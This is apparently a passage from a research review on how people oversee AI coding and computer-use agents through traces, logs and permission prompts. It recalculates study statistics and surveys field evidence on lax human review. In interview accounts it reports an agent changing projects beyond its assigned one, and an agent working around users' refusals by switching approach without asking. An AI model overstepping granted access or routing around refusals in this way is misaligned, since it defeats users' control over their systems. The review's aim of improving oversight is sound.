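The last two Magentic-UI studies were Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a person behind the scenes does what software would do in the finished product. AgentTrace was also a mock-up. A working version of either could omit information or get it wrong, as HANSEL did when it selected evidence automatically.

AgentTrace has some room for error. Suppose that the mock-up displayed every planted action, that a working version displays only a share *s* of them, and that people find 76% of those and none of the rest. They would then find

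0.76 × *s*

of all the anomalies. This falls to 42%, the rate with the summary and log, when *s* is about 55%. By this rough estimate, the software could miss more than four anomalies in ten before people did as badly as they had with the log. It would have less room if it also displayed false entries, or if a clean-looking summary of changes persuaded people to stop reading.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that an automated version of their interface might produce different annotations and would need its own evaluation. Their case is harder than AgentTrace's because the software would have to interpret the task to decide whether an answer met a requirement.

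### Seeing the same run twice

Each of Peng and Li's participants inspected all three runs with both displays. A participant who found the .bashrc edit in AgentTrace first would know to look for it in the log, and one who started with the log would inspect the run a second time in AgentTrace.

Peng and Li varied the order, which removes this problem only if people carry over as much from one display as from the other. They probably carried over more from AgentTrace, because it showed more. People who saw it first would then have done unusually well with the log, and the measured benefit of AgentTrace would be too small. Its ratings, however, may be too high, because participants who have seen both displays can easily guess which one the researchers designed and may rate it more kindly.

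Comparing only the first display each person saw for each run would avoid the first problem but would leave about half as much data. Showing each person a different run in each display, as the final Magentic-UI study did, would also avoid it.

### AgentTrace's p-values, recalculated

Peng and Li used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the change in each person's score between the two displays. The test ranks the 12 changes by size, from 1 for the smallest to 12 for the largest. W is the sum of the ranks of the people who did better with AgentTrace. If everyone had done better, W would be 78, the sum of all 12 ranks.

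The p-value then comes from counting patterns of rises and falls, as in the AgentGUI study. With 12 people there are 2¹² = 4,096 patterns. For confidence in judging safety, W was 68, so the people whose ratings fell had ranks adding up to 10. In 43 of the 4,096 patterns, that sum is 10 or less. The test also counts equally extreme results in the opposite direction, so

*p* = 2 × 43 ÷ 4,096 = 0.021.

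The paper gives 0.004. The table repeats this calculation for the other measures.

| Measure | W | p in the paper | p recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 74 | .001 | .003 |
| Recovery planning | 72 | .002 | .007 |
| Perceived control | 71 | .002 | .009 |
| Factual questions | 70.5 | .003 | about .01 |
| Confidence in judging safety | 68 | .004 | .021 |
| Risky actions identified | 66 | .005 | .034 if all 12 scores changed |
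| Calibrated trust judgment | 63.5 | .008 | .05 to .06 if all 12 scores changed |

The recalculated values in the first five rows are about three to five times those in the paper, but still below the usual .05 threshold. Ties between participants would shift the exact values somewhat.

The last two rows depend on how many scores changed, which the paper does not report. Researchers usually drop anyone whose score did not change. With 11 people left, the ranks add up to only 66, so a W above 66 means all 12 scores changed. For risky actions, W is exactly 66. Either all 12 scores changed and p is .034, or one score stayed the same, the other 11 all improved, and p is .001. For the trust rating, p is between .05 and .06 if all 12 scores changed and about .004 if only 11 did.

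The recalculation therefore doesn't change the main result, that people understood the runs better with AgentTrace and probably found more of the planted actions. The difference in trust ratings may not have passed the significance test. A low p-value also only makes chance an unlikely explanation. It doesn't resolve the problems with the instruction to look, the missing data on false alarms or the repeated runs.

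### How many judgements a small effect needs

In the final Magentic-UI study, participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the original trace (73%) and 37 of 48 with the new interface (77%). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say openly that they lacked the resources for a study with high statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect. A standard formula estimates how many judgements a study would need for each display to confirm a difference of this size:

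*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracy rates. The 7.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. With rates of 35/48 and 37/48, the numerator is about 0.374 and the denominator about 0.00174, so *n* is roughly 1,700.

The study had 48 judgements per display. At four per person, 1,700 judgements would take more than 400 people. The number needed could be higher, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, or lower, because each person used both displays and can be compared with themselves. With 48 independent judgements per display, a study could reliably detect only gains of about 20 percentage points or more.

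A four-point gain might still be worth having. It means one more correct verdict in every 24, so someone who delegates work to an agent every day would soon benefit.

Waiting for natural anomalies would require participants to review many more runs. Each display in that study had 24 judgements of wrong answers. If 2% of runs went wrong, participants would have to review 1,200 runs per display to encounter that many. Planting anomalies avoids this extra work but makes them unrealistically common.

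### How developers check agents at work

Researchers have recently begun to study how people oversee agents outside prepared scenarios. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who regularly used coding agents at work. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Studies of traces mostly test reviewing. A developer who has already confined the agent to one folder may need the trace only to confirm that it stayed there.

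The developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers' oversight as "efficient, not perfect". The researchers chose heavy users, who should understand agents better than most people, and expect others to have more trouble. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the reported habits may partly reflect that company.

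Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 74% said they reviewed an agent's changes by hand, and 67% said they checked its reasoning, logs or sequence of actions. These figures suggest a large audience for traceability interfaces, though 42% of the 107 people who answered the later questions said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee, describing a three-hour deadline, said, "I'm not going to read anything."

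Yet 58% wanted a lasting record or audit log. They may want to consult it only when something breaks, with a particular question in mind, such as why a second project had stopped working. A study in which everyone inspects every run does not test this use, although the AgentTrace study's questions about recovery come close.

The interviews also suggest that the kinds of anomalies planted in studies resemble those in real use. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the person couldn't tell whether this was consistent with the refusals. A permission history or a provenance view could plausibly have helped both people.

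Of the respondents, 48% said they read permission requests carefully and 21% said they approved them by default, though people may overstate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When the agent overreached, the participant had usually approved the action explicitly.

### What usage data adds

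Agent makers can see what their users click, and Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one prompt in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence that people approve without reading.

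Users were much more likely to reject Claude Code's plans, turning down 39% of them. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may give them more to disagree with. Either way, people seem to do much of their correcting before the work begins, whereas they would review a trace after the work is done.

*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) reports that four software engineers became less attentive as they used the coding agent Cline to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. All four concentrated while planning the task, and three carefully reread their conversation with the agent. Once Cline started writing code, two of the engineers looked around the room, and a third made the remark that became the paper's title. At the end, they mostly checked whether the spreadsheet was right, and the one who found a problem then gave the agent clearer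 instructions.

In a survey immediately afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did. The number of functions hardly matters to someone who needs a spreadsheet, so forgetting it is weak evidence of poor oversight. Failing to understand the first function is more worrying. This was a set task with a moderator in the room, so it resembles a scenario study more than everyday work. The participants may have paid more attention than usual because someone was taking notes.

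There is also far more to read in practice than in most studies. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, and a typical session had about four prompts. At 240 words a minute, reading all the output would take about ten minutes per prompt and forty minutes per session, or longer if much of it was code. AgentTrace's participants spent 30 to 45 minutes on three runs, viewing each in two displays, including the time they spent answering questions.

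Users whom Anthropic rated as experts in the task received about 3,200 words per prompt, compared with 600 for novices. Experts may be able to skip more of this text safely. But an interface tested on short runs may be least practical for experts, who have the most to read and could judge the work best.

Experience also changes how people supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic figures showing that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step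 in when something goes wrong.

If that is right, experienced users depend on noticing trouble, and a good display could help them more than it helps beginners. But these figures can't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments, and they don't include what people read. Someone who studies a trace for ten minutes and finds nothing wrong looks the same in the data as someone who never opened it.

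Users also answer fewer prompts than before. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In auto mode, a classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user each time. People who once saw each command before it ran may now learn of it only if they check the record.

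Nearly all of this evidence concerns professional software developers. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home to sort files and answer messages probably knows less about shell settings than they do. Peng and Li's study included less technical people, which is an advantage over most of the workplace research.

### Early studies as guides to design

The concern that convenient tests can mislead predates computer-use agents. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca and colleagues compared ways of testing AI explanations, using decisions about the fat content of meals. In one common test, called a proxy task, people predicted what the AI would decide. The results did not predict how well explanations helped people make the decisions themselves. People's ratings of trust and preference did not predict their performance either.

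A user has to decide whether to look at a run at all, what to accept and what to undo. Finding planted actions in a stranger's run is closer to that task than predicting an AI's answer, but it is still a proxy. The participants' ratings of their own trust and understanding are the sort of subjective measure that Buçinca and colleagues warned about.

Researchers can reasonably defend small studies as a way to improve a design, not to settle how large its effect is. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made their displays by hand so that they could change them quickly, and each of the first two studies shaped the next design. Building working software at each stage would have taken much longer, and they would have thrown most of it away.

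Small studies are also good at revealing problems. If one user in five would stumble over some part of an interface, the chance that at least one of 12 participants does so is

1 − 0.8¹² = 93%.

AgentTrace's provenance inspector confused some of the 12 people in the study, and Peng and Li did not need to know the exact share of users it would confuse to decide that it needed work. Results from 12 people cannot establish how much better users in general would detect anomalies, or whether their trust would follow the agent's reliability over months of use.

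Peng and Li present their results as initial evidence and say they were not evaluating a full deployment. Catalan and colleagues call their work formative and plan to recruit more people, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ask for studies closer to everyday use. Such a study could borrow from both kinds of research by having people use an agent for their own work for several weeks, after agreeing that false entries might occasionally appear in its traces. Like Anthropic's altered prompts, these entries would change only what the screen displayed and would not affect anyone's computer. Researchers would know which entries were false and could keep them rare. They could also count how often people flagged genuine, harmless actions and how often they never opened the trace.
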